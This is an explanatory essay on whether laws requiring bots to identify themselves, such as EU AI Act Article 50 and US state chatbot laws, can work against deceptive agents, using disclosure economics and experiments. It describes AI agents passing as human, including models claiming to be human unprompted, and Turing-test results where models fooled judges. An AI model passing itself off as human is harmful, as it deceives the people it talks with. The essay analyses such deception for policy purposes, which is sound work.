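# Can rules that require bots to identify themselves work if deceptive AI agents ignore them?

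## What do bot self-identification rules ask for, and who has to obey them?

A bot self-identification rule is a law or platform rule that requires a bot to disclose that it is a bot. California passed one of the first such laws in 2018, the European Union's took effect in August 2026, and more than a dozen American states have passed one for chatbots. The people with the most to hide have the most reason to ignore these rules. A parcel company loses almost nothing by telling customers that its delivery-tracking chatbot is software, but someone who runs fifty fake profiles to sell a worthless investment would lose the sale by disclosing that they are bots.

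A bot is an online account or program whose messages or actions come mostly from software. Many bots follow a fixed script, but an AI agent is a bot that runs on an AI model and chooses its own steps toward a goal, which may include browsing, buying or writing to people. The operator is the person or firm that runs a bot and sets its instructions, and the provider is the firm that makes the underlying AI model or system. One firm can be both, as when a bank builds its own assistant, but often they are separate firms with little contact. For example, a letting agency might rent an agent from a software company and tell it to write to tenants as "Anna". A deceptive agent is a bot that passes as human, so the agency is running one if tenants take Anna for a person. An agent may pass as human because the operator wants it to or because the model does so unprompted.

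### Three duties

The most familiar requirement is an opening notice, such as a line at the top of a chat window or a sentence at the start of a phone call, saying that this is an AI system. It reaches people who didn't suspect they were dealing with one. But people stop reading notices they see everywhere, and someone who receives a forwarded message may never see the notice.

A duty to answer truthfully applies only when a person asks whether they are talking to a human. It forbids the lie most useful to a deceiver, which is claiming to be human, but people have little reason to ask if the bot is convincing.

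The remaining duty is to include a machine-readable mark. This may be metadata in a file or a watermark, a pattern in the content that software can detect but readers can't notice. A platform could check millions of messages for such marks automatically, but they wouldn't help a tenant reading Anna's email on a phone.

### Whose cooperation does the rule need?

A rule needs the cooperation of whomever it binds, and lawmakers have three candidates.

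Bot self-identification rules can bind the operator, as California's bot law does. In the letting example, the rule then relies on the same agency that picked the name Anna.

Rules can bind the provider, so that the software company has to build the notice in too firmly for the agency using the bot to instruct it away. The software company is more likely to comply than the agency, because it gains little from passing the bot off as human, is easy to trace and has other customers to lose. However, an operator can leave the regulated market, since anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model, run it privately and remove any notice that came with it.

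Rules can also bind the platform, meaning the site or mail service that carries the messages. These rules don't depend on the sender's cooperation, but they require the platform to work out which accounts are bots, which self-identification was meant to make unnecessary.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European Union places the duty to make bots identify themselves on providers. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" no later than the first interaction. Article 50(2) also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Operators, whom the Act calls deployers, have no general duty to disclose that their bot is a bot, but they must label deepfakes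 and some published text, and tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it reads these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose text it approved on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, with reminders where the risk is higher, as with children, financial advice or AI companions. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does a vague word like "assistant" or a hidden watermark on its own. The Commission also reads Article 50(1) as requiring providers to build systems that disclose they are AI whenever a person asks what they are dealing with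 or seems confused about it.

The Commission goes further for AI agents. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts has to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will deal with people, in which case they must build and instruct it to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. A legal commentary in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that this stretches the Act, which covers systems *intended* to interact with people, to include agents *capable* of doing so. A court could reject this broad reading, but regulators are already passing it on. Slovenia's AKOS, for example, tells providers that agents able to interact with people fall under the duty.

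Providers need not give notice if it is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the system is artificial. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if every player can plainly tell that nobody else is there. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify, nor does a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal. If the audience includes children or elderly people, the provider has to judge by what would be obvious to them. The exception therefore does not cover deceptive agents, because it is not obvious that a bot passing for a person is artificial.

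The disclosure duty in Article 50 does not cover every case. Scripts that send fixed replies are exempt because they are not AI systems. An employee who properly reviews an AI draft before sending it counts as the other party and does not have to give notice. Police may use undercover AI agents where the law authorises it. A foreign provider that never offered its system in the EU is not covered merely because someone misuses the system to reach Europeans. A developer who releases only an open-source model, without a finished system around it, also has no duty under Article 50. Whoever turns that model into a bot and puts it into service becomes the provider, so the whole duty may fall on someone who intends to break it.

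As long as the letting agency only uses the rented agent, it is a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. It would become a provider if it modified the system and put it into service under its own name. The Commission's example of a modification is new training data, so it is unclear whether the instruction "you are Anna" would be enough. EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices, might still apply to the agency.

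The duty also does not cover platforms that only carry other people's AI content, because the Commission does not treat them as deployers. But the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks and labels that others have applied.

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Only the marking duty had a grace period, which applied only to systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Anyone may complain to the authorities.

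National market surveillance bodies do most of the enforcing, but some may not be ready. On 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities that the Act requires and six had designated neither, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Denmark still had no national supervisor when the rules began to apply, according to the Danish newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026). The Commission's own enforcement body, the AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. These went to makers of general-purpose AI models, which a separate part of the Act covers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine or formal case under Article 50(1) seems to have become public by early December 2026, but the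 rules had applied for only four months, so this shows little.

### The American state laws

In the United States, the rules come from the states. Five of them (California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine) passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). By late August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 such laws in 15 states, 14 of which require a notice that the chatbot is not human. New York and California have each added a law since, which makes at least 18. Most of these laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve of the companion laws it compared require a clear AI notice; three were in force by September 2026 and nine take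 effect in 2027. New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island also require a reminder every three hours for all users, and Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Most of the companion laws exempt customer-service and business tools, so they do little for a stranger who gets a message from an invented person. Legislators were worried about users who open a companion app on purpose, especially children, and who might forget what the companion is or grow too attached to it.

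### How operators and models break the rule

A person who meets an unannounced bot cannot tell why there was no notice. There are three quite different reasons.

An operator may be honest but careless. For example, a shop might install a chatbot and disclose it only in its terms of use. Guidance, sensible default settings and occasional fines should fix most such cases.

An operator may deliberately hide that it is using a bot. Many who do so are already committing fraud or breaking a platform's rules, so a penalty for failing to disclose the bot adds little to what they risk, and nothing if nobody can find them. EU authorities may consider whether a breach was negligent or intentional when they set a fine, but they have to find the offender first.

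A model may also claim to be human without anyone having told it to, and the operator may not know. Only the provider can change how the model was trained, so a rule that binds providers suits this case best. Washington's law requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly presenting themselves as human to any user. New York's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is narrower. It bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

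### What it would mean for a rule to work

People who argue about whether these rules work often have different results in mind. One result is that honest bots become recognisable, so a customer knows the helpdesk is software and can decide how far to trust it. This only requires willing people to cooperate. Another is that the rule deters deceivers or helps to catch them, which is much harder for the reasons above.

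The third is that recipients judge unlabelled senders more accurately, and a rule can make this worse even as it makes honest bots easier to recognise. In an invented example, 100 messages arrive from strangers, of which 60 come from people, 20 from honest bots and 20 from deceptive bots. Without a rule, a wary recipient correctly gives each message a 40% chance of coming from a bot. Once the honest bots label themselves, 20 of the 80 unlabelled messages still come from bots, so the true chance for those is 25%. A recipient who knows this is better informed than before. A recipient who assumes that every unlabelled message comes from a person will trust 20 deceptive messages that they might have doubted before.

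## When does silence reveal what a sender is?

How suspicious we should be of an unmarked message depends on which senders could have marked theirs and chose not to. Around 1980, economists studied the same problem for goods whose quality only the seller knows. They found that buyers can often work out what a silent seller is hiding if sellers of good products can prove their quality cheaply. Sellers of the best products prove their quality first, then sellers of the next best, until only those with the worst stay silent. Economists call this unraveling.

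### How unraveling works

Suppose five people each want to sell a used phone. The phones look alike but are worth $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, and buyers know that range. A repair shop will test any phone for free and write its value in a report that nobody can forge.

If nobody shows a report, buyers can't tell the phones apart, so they pay the average, $300. The owner of the $500 phone does better by showing a report. Buyers then know that a phone without a report is one of the other four, which are worth $250 on average, so they pay $250 for it. The owner of the $400 phone now does better by showing a report too, which lowers the price without one to $200. The owner of the $300 phone does the same, the price falls to $150, and then the owner of the $200 phone also shows a report. Only the $100 phone is left without a report, so buyers know what it is worth.

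This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different kinds of sender choose different signals, so the signal reveals the kind of sender. It is stable because no seller gains by switching signals. A seller who hid a good report would get $100.

*A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) applied the idea to labour markets, where above-average workers are underpaid if employers pay everyone the average. These workers can leave or get a certificate, and certification "unravels from the top down".

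Unraveling can happen even with a single seller, as Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In his example, a seller offers a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could truthfully have promised "at least three". If he promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have promised at least seven. The seller may as well give the exact number. Grossman was extending an argument he and Oliver Hart made about takeover bids in 1980.

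Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can omit facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any missing information is very bad news, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Silence reveals what a seller is only if buyers can check the seller's claims, proof costs little, and buyers know that a silent seller could have shown proof and hold the silence against it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, lists several more conditions, including that every buyer wants higher quality and that buyers know how common each level of quality is. Real markets often don't meet these conditions. Restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until a law made them publish, and hospital patients may keep believing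 that their hospital is above average even if it discloses nothing.

### A labelling rule starts at the wrong end

Unraveling begins with the senders who gain from being identified. When strangers write to each other online, those are usually the humans, because most people would rather answer a person than a bot. If unraveling worked here, humans would be the first to offer proof, and the bots would be left over, like the $100 phone. A self-identification rule instead requires the bots to come forward first.

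The rule's one advantage is that recipients can believe a label without checking it, because hardly any human gains by claiming to be a bot. But a sender that admits to being a bot may lose the conversation. A deceptive agent can type "I am human" as easily as a person can, so a recipient learns nothing from it. Grossman made a similar point about doctors. Anyone can look up where a doctor went to medical school, but the claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check. The claim to be human is precise enough, but the recipient of a message usually has no way to check it. The claim becomes informative only with a credential, meaning evidence that the recipient can check.

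In the phone market, a rule like this would make the owner of the $100 phone label it while the others say nothing. The average value of the unlabelled phones then rises from $300 to $350, and their price rises with it, so anyone else with a bad phone has more reason to keep quiet. The opposite happened when the owner of the best phone came forward, because the price of unlabelled phones fell and the next owner had a reason to follow. Like the owner of the $100 phone, honest bots that label themselves give deceptive ones more reason to keep quiet. Any pressure on deceivers has to come from somewhere else, such as penalties for hiding.

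Grossman also distinguished laws that require sellers to disclose from laws that forbid them to lie. If buyers can check every claim for free, a ban on lying is enough, because good sellers will disclose their quality and buyers will infer that the rest have something worse to sell. Washington's requirement that providers stop their chatbots from presenting themselves as human is a ban on lying. It could help a lot if recipients could tell true claims from false ones, because people would then say they were human and recipients would notice when a sender didn't. If recipients can't tell, the ban helps mainly against careless providers, who would also have obeyed a labelling rule.

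Some bots benefit when a website recognises them. One example is a search engine's crawler, which reads web pages to index them, because sites want to appear in search results. Such bots have a reason to prove which agent they are, and their proof could start an unraveling among agents.

### Why honest senders keep quiet too

Even if humans could prove they are human, recipients could not treat silence as a sign of a bot unless nearly all humans did prove it. Economists have found several reasons why good sellers don't disclose their quality, and most of these reasons also apply to people online.

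The simplest reason unraveling can stop is that disclosure costs money. Suppose the repair shop charges $120 for its report. The owners of the $500 and $400 phones still gain by paying. The owner of the $300 phone would have $180 left after the fee, which is less than the $200 that buyers now pay for a phone without a report, so unraveling stops there. The three worst phones sell for $200 each, and the owner of the $100 phone gets $100 more than it is worth. In general, when disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some threshold disclose. Dranove and Jin trace this result to Grossman and Hart and to Boyan Jovanovic, and Robert Verrecchia developed a version for companies that report to investors.

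Getting a credential takes time and may mean giving up some privacy. People who apply for jobs or sell furniture online may think it worth the trouble, but people who argue about football on a forum probably won't. An employer should therefore worry more about a missing credential than a football fan should.

When proof is costly, sellers can also produce too much of it. The two phone reports cost $240 in total, but the five phones are worth $1,500 in total with or without them. The owners who paid for reports only moved money from the other sellers to themselves. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than society needs, and that governments should, if anything, subsidise sales without disclosure. But he warned that this result seems to depend on assuming that nobody can lie. Bots do lie, and a credential that prevents fraud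 does more than move money between honest people, so his case against mandates applies only weakly to bots.

A sender may also have nothing to show. Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985 for company managers who may or may not have received news about their firm. Investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so bad news can stay hidden. Suppose the phone reports are free again, and five more sellers with the same range of phones live too far from the shop to have them tested. The owners of the tested $100 and $200 phones can now withhold their reports and hide among these sellers. The price of a phone without a report settles at about $257, the average of those two phones and the five untested ones. Online, deceptive bots can hide in the same way among people who have no credential or have never heard of one.

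Good sellers sometimes keep quiet because offering proof would make them look worse. Economists call this countersignalling. For *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) collected voicemail greetings and course syllabuses from lecturers with doctorates at 26 economics departments in one American state. Titles such as "Dr" or "Professor" were free to use, but in departments that award doctorates, which tend to be more prestigious, only 6 of 128 lecturers used one in their greeting and 1 of 124 on a syllabus. In the other departments, 33 of 121 used one in their greeting and 29 of 70 on a syllabus.

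Harbaugh and To's explanation is that audiences usually already know something about a sender. Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and that anyone above 0.4 can show a certificate. Better senders are more likely to meet someone who has heard good things about them. If audiences believe that only people who barely passed would show the certificate, they will estimate the quality of anyone who shows it at 0.4. A sender who barely passed can expect an estimate of about 0.47 by staying silent, and better senders can expect higher ones, so nobody shows the certificate and nothing contradicts the belief. This can only happen if the certificate is easy to get or the audience already thinks well of most senders. In this example, a pass mark above 0.5 would make everyone who passes show the certificate.

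As long as most accounts belong to people, most senders would qualify for a credential showing that they are human. By Harbaugh and To's reasoning, people with a good reputation may not bother with it, and someone who displays it prominently may look as if they have something to prove. The analogy is imperfect because Harbaugh and To model quality on a scale, while this credential shows only that its owner is human. Displaying an unforgeable credential can't make an account look less human, but it could make its owner look less trustworthy or less established. If bots outnumbered people, recipients would expect less of an unknown account, and the credential would be worth showing. Harbaugh and To also note that a third party can disclose the good news, so that the sender doesn't look too eager. A platform could do this by displaying the credential on every account that has one.

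Similar patterns appear outside universities. *Silence is Safest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, cites research finding that the best business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling ones the most likely, and that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings tend not to display them. Bond and Zeng explain this differently, suggesting that senders may not know what their audience wants. A firm with very risky prospects will please some investors and put off others. If it dislikes that gamble, it does better to say nothing and accept a middling price. This could apply to honest bots too. Some customers would rather have an instant answer from software than wait for a person, while others hang up on it. An operator who can't tell which kind is calling may prefer to leave it unclear whether a bot is answering, even with nothing to hide.

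### A hundred accounts

An invented example shows how much these silent people matter. Of 100 accounts on a platform, 70 belong to humans and 30 are bots. When a labelling rule takes effect, 20 of the bots obey it and the other 10, which are deceptive agents, ignore it. Later, some of the humans get credentials. An account with neither a label nor a credential is unmarked.

| Situation | Unmarked accounts | Bots among them | Chance that an unmarked account is a bot |
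| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 20 bots carry labels | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Labels, and half the humans hold credentials | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| Labels, and nine in ten humans hold credentials | 17 | 10 | 59% |

If a recipient gains one point by answering a human and loses three by answering a bot, the recipient should answer an unmarked account only if the chance that it is a bot is below 25%.

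Before the rule, each account has a 30% chance of being a bot, so the recipient ignores everyone. Once the honest bots carry labels, the chance for an unmarked account falls to 12.5%, and the recipient answers all 80 of them. Seventy people get a reply, and the recipient gains 70 points and loses 30, for a net gain of 40 instead of the zero from ignoring everyone. But the ten deceptive bots now get replies too, although they have done nothing differently.

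When half the humans hold credentials, the chance that an unmarked sender is a bot is 22%. That is still below 25%, so the recipient answers everyone and the credentials make no difference to the deceivers. Two-thirds of the humans would need credentials to bring the chance back up to 30%, where it was before the labelling rule.

With nine in ten humans holding credentials, an unmarked account is more likely than not to be a bot. The recipient therefore answers the 63 people with credentials and ignores the other 17 accounts, so the deceptive bots get no replies. The recipient also ignores the seven people who have no credential, perhaps because they lack suitable documents or want to stay anonymous, since it can't tell them apart from the bots.

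Even if an unmarked account has a 59% chance of being a bot, a deceiver has no reason to obey the labelling rule, because a label would raise that chance to 100%. The reason to hide disappears only when every human holds a credential. Recipients then know that any unmarked account is a bot, so they no longer need the rule and a deceiver loses nothing by obeying it.

The ten deceivers could respond by getting credentials themselves. Suppose nine in ten humans hold credentials and all ten deceivers buy or borrow one. Ten of the 73 accounts with credentials (14%) are now bots. All seven unmarked accounts belong to humans, so a recipient who ignores unmarked accounts would turn away only real people.

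Economists have disagreed about how much damage such errors do. Viscusi assumed perfect certification, and a 1991 paper by De and Nabar argued that imperfect certification rules out full separation. The later note *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* finds that separation is possible if the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy. An imperfect credential can therefore be useful, but only if it is much harder for deceivers to get than for ordinary people.

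### Do people distrust silence enough?

The hundred-account example assumes a recipient who works out the odds correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a game at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Their 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds in pairs that changed at random. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it only to the sender. The sender could report the number or stay silent but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher.

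Under full unraveling, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1. Unraveling was only partial. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s about 80% of the time, but they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s only 11% of the time.

Receivers distrusted silence, but not enough. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average, but the numbers that senders hid averaged between 1.7 and 1.8. Senders with a 1 therefore benefited from staying silent, because receivers guessed more than a full point too high on average.

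The receivers were wrong partly because they underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. Without feedback, they estimated that senders reported about 27% of their 2s, when the true figure was about 42%, and their estimate for 3s was also too low. As a result, they thought the silent group contained more middling numbers than it did. Someone who underestimates how many humans have credentials would similarly trust unmarked accounts too much.

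When Jin and colleagues had some participants play once more for ten times the money, the receivers' mistakes were about as large as before. In a separate version with 84 people and numbers from 1 to 10, receivers' guesses averaged 3.4 when the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

Repeated feedback made guesses more accurate in a group of 90 participants who saw the true number after every round. When the sender was silent, the average guess fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, close to the true average of 1.46. Senders in this group responded by reporting half of their 2s, compared with about 42% in the groups without feedback.

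Summary statistics did not have this effect. After the 45 rounds, the experimenters showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported each number, which was enough to work out the right guess for silence. Those participants' guesses did not improve over five more rounds. So publishing the share of bots among a platform's unmarked accounts might not change users' behaviour much, although five rounds is a short test.

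Most people who get messages from strangers are like the participants who got no feedback. Someone who loses money to a scam may learn weeks later that the person they were writing to didn't exist, and someone who had a harmless chat with a bot may never find out. The game was also easier in some ways than judging strangers online, because receivers knew that every sender had a number, could report it for free and couldn't lie about it. Someone looking at an unmarked account doesn't know whether its owner could have got a credential, or has even heard of one.

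Jin and colleagues concluded that buyers who get fast, precise feedback may eventually push sellers into full disclosure. When feedback is slow, as with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, a legal duty to disclose may be necessary. But a duty on restaurants works because an inspector can visit a kitchen whose owner posts no grade, and the operator of an anonymous account is much harder to find.

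## Why do operators hide their bots, and what would stop them?

Operators hide their bots because some people won't deal with a bot if they know it is one. The more customers an operator would lose by disclosing, the more it gains by hiding, and the heavier the penalty would have to be to stop it.

### What disclosure costs

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects sales is older than today's AI models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to tightly structured loan-renewal calls from chatbots or human workers. Bots that didn't say they were bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Bots that disclosed it before the conversation sold at least 79.7% less. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended calls early and thought the bot less knowledgeable and empathetic.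 The loss was smaller when the bot disclosed late in the call or the customer had used AI before.

Later studies mostly found smaller losses. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice bot call 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to the bot's speech raised the response rate by more than 5.6%, and it still helped when the bot disclosed itself. A policy brief from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), recommends combining early disclosure with humour, emojis and personalisation. EU law requires the notice no later than the first interaction, so this advice fits it better than late disclosure does.

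Online shoppers may not mind a bot. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent that disclosed itself in its greeting with the human chat staff of 20 shopping and travel sites. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with the AI went on to buy, book or leave their details, against 11.20% with a human. A conversation cost $0.06 with the AI and $3.40 with a human. Tannenbaum runs the company that makes the agent, and he found many of the sites through his own network. He didn't test an undisclosed version, which might have sold more.

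Bots do worse than people at some tasks. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were much less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay overdue debts. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom only humans had called. The study compared AI callers with human callers, so it can't separate the effect of borrowers knowing that the caller is a bot from the effect of the bot's skill.

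An operator loses little by labeling a bot if people already assume they are talking to one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone in both groups knew it was a chatbot. When the label also disclosed that the bot was meant to persuade them and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and people judged the campaign behind the bot more harshly. The experiment couldn't measure how many people would have refused to talk to a bot, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

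Some operators may care more about hiding their aim than hiding the bot, and self-identification rules mostly don't address hidden aims. But hiding the aim can make a bot less persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

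These studies cover different countries, tasks and generations of bot, so they can't show a clear decline over time. Disclosure probably hurts operators most when they contact strangers who expect a human, and least when customers open a chat window expecting software.

### When hiding pays

Hiding pays if it earns an operator more than it can expect to lose. Let *g* be the extra profit from hiding in one conversation, *q* the chance that the operator gets caught and has to pay, *F* the penalty, and *L* the business it loses because people trust it less. The operator gains by hiding if

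*g* > *q* × (*F* + *L*).

Suppose a hidden bot sells to 5 in 100 people it calls, at a profit of $12.50 per sale, or 62.5 cents per call. If disclosure cut sales by 80%, as in the 2019 experiment, the operator would earn 12.5 cents per call, so hiding would bring in an extra 50 cents. The consumer law that California can use to enforce its bot law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. At the maximum fine, and ignoring any loss of trust, hiding would lose money if the chance of being fined for a call were above 1 in 5,000. If disclosure cut sales by only 11%, hiding would bring in about 7 cents extra per call, and a chance above about 1 in 36,000 would make it unprofitable.

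Whether fines deter operators depends largely on how courts count violations. If an operator gains $50,000 from 100,000 hidden calls and a court counts every call, the fine could reach $250 million, so a chance of punishment above 1 in 5,000 would still be enough to deter the whole campaign. If the court counts the campaign as a single violation, the fine is $2,500, and hiding is profitable even if punishment is certain. A small firm also can't lose more than it has. If the operator has only $100,000, the chance of punishment must exceed one in two to deter it, however large the fine.

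The risk of losing customers' trust can deter operators from hiding their bots, even without a regulator. If hiding a bot earns an extra $0.50 a call, and each customer who finds out takes away $100 in future profit, hiding loses money once more than 1 in 200 customers find out. Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted colleagues, professors and investment funds less if they disclosed using AI, and less still if a third party exposed it. The experiments were about people who use AI in their work, so the size of the effect may differ for bots that pass as human. In an article for Stuff (2025), Schilke and Reimann wrote that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a strictly enforced disclosure policy.

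### A model of creators who conceal AI

In the simple condition above, the penalty is fixed. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, let a content platform such as YouTube choose the penalty, and whether to require disclosure at all, while its creators decide whether to obey. Their model uses these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *v* | Quality of AI content, with human content counted as 1 |
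| *c* | Cost of making content without AI |
| *δ* | Share of that cost that remains when a creator uses AI |
| *β* | Chance that the platform's detector classifies an item correctly |
| *f* | Share of its value that AI content keeps once viewers know it is AI |
| *k* | Share of that reduced value left if the creator tried to hide the AI |
| *p* | Penalty for hiding, if detected |
| *r* | Platform's share of revenue |

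Audiences differ, so *f* varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. An illustrator whose followers prize handmade work has a low *f*, and someone who makes spreadsheet tutorials probably has a high one. Each creator picks the most profitable of three options:

- work without AI and earn (1 − *r*) − *c*
- use AI and disclose it, and earn (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*
- use AI and hide it, and earn (1 − *r*)[(1 − *β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*)] − *δc*

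Comparing the last two gives a version of the deterrence condition. A creator who uses AI does better to hide it if

(1 − *β*)(*v* − *fv*) > *β*(*p* + *fv* − *fkv*).

The left side is the chance of escaping detection times the loss of value that hiding avoids. The right side is the chance of detection times the penalty plus the lost trust.

Suppose AI content is as good as human content (*v* = 1), the detector is right 60% of the time and a creator caught hiding keeps 80% of the labelled value. If viewers value labelled content at half its worth, the creator earns 0.5 by disclosing, before commission and costs, and 0.64 by hiding if there is no penalty. A penalty above about 0.23 makes disclosure the better choice. If viewers value labelled content at 80% of its worth, disclosing earns 0.8 and hiding only 0.78, so the creator discloses even without a penalty. When creators use all three options,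 those with the most sceptical audiences work without AI, those in the middle hide it and those with the most accepting audiences disclose it.

The platform takes a share of revenue but gains nothing when creators save on production, so creators may switch to AI even if their viewers like the result less. A disclosure rule discourages this, but it also lowers the value of good AI content by labeling it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rule raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate.

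With the values from their charts and AI halving production costs, a disclosure rule is better than no rule under their formulas when AI content is worth between about 0.64 and 1.36 times as much as human content. Below 0.64, nobody uses AI, so a rule changes nothing. Above 1.36, the platform loses more from the labels than it gains by discouraging weak AI content. If AI saves only a tenth of production costs, the range narrows to 0.93 to 1.07.

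The penalty that works best for a platform with such a rule also changes as AI improves. A penalty pushes some creators who would hide AI back to human work and others into labelling. The return to human work benefits the platform as long as that work is better than what those creators would have hidden. Labelling always reduces engagement, and this loss matters more as AI content gets better. In the same example, the platform should stop all hiding until AI content is worth 1.3 times as much as human content, tolerate some hiding until about 1.9 times, and then drop the penalty. The rule always makes AI use more visible and leaves creators as a group worse off.

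With bots that talk to people, too, detection is imperfect, some audiences mind AI more than others, and getting caught hurts an operator more than disclosing the bot. But the argument for looser enforcement depends on who enforces the rule. The platform in the model earns more when good AI content passes as human, whereas a regulator wants people to know what they are dealing with. So better AI doesn't justify looser enforcement by a regulator, though it might for a social network that profits from lively accounts.

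The model also assumes that the platform can penalise any creator it detects, and that creators it wrongly flags can clear themselves without losing anything. In practice, a platform may be unable to penalise an anonymous operator, and a person mistaken for a bot may lose their account for weeks. The model leaves out fraud. For a scammer, *f* is close to zero because a labelled bot would earn nothing, so a penalty can make the scam unprofitable but can't make disclosure the better option.

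### How often does anyone notice?

People do little better than guessing at telling AI from humans in text conversations. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's experiments, judges chatted with a person and an AI at once and tried to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it was told to play a particular character, according to *Who are you?* (2026). UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models also passed the test in 15-minute conversations.

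Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish speakers to do better at spotting bots, because AI models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Their 36 judges could ask whatever they liked, with no time limit. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on language, especially on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. The sample was small, but the judges knew that one of the two they were talking to was a bot, whereas people answering a message from a stranger usually don't know whether a bot is involved.

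Software is better than people at telling bots from humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's work, each with one conversation with a human and one with an AI. The original human judges had told them apart correctly 54.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the commercial detector GPTZero, 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. When the bots played a character, accuracy fell to 39.9% for the human judges and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. However, the bots were older models, so the detectors may do worse against current ones.

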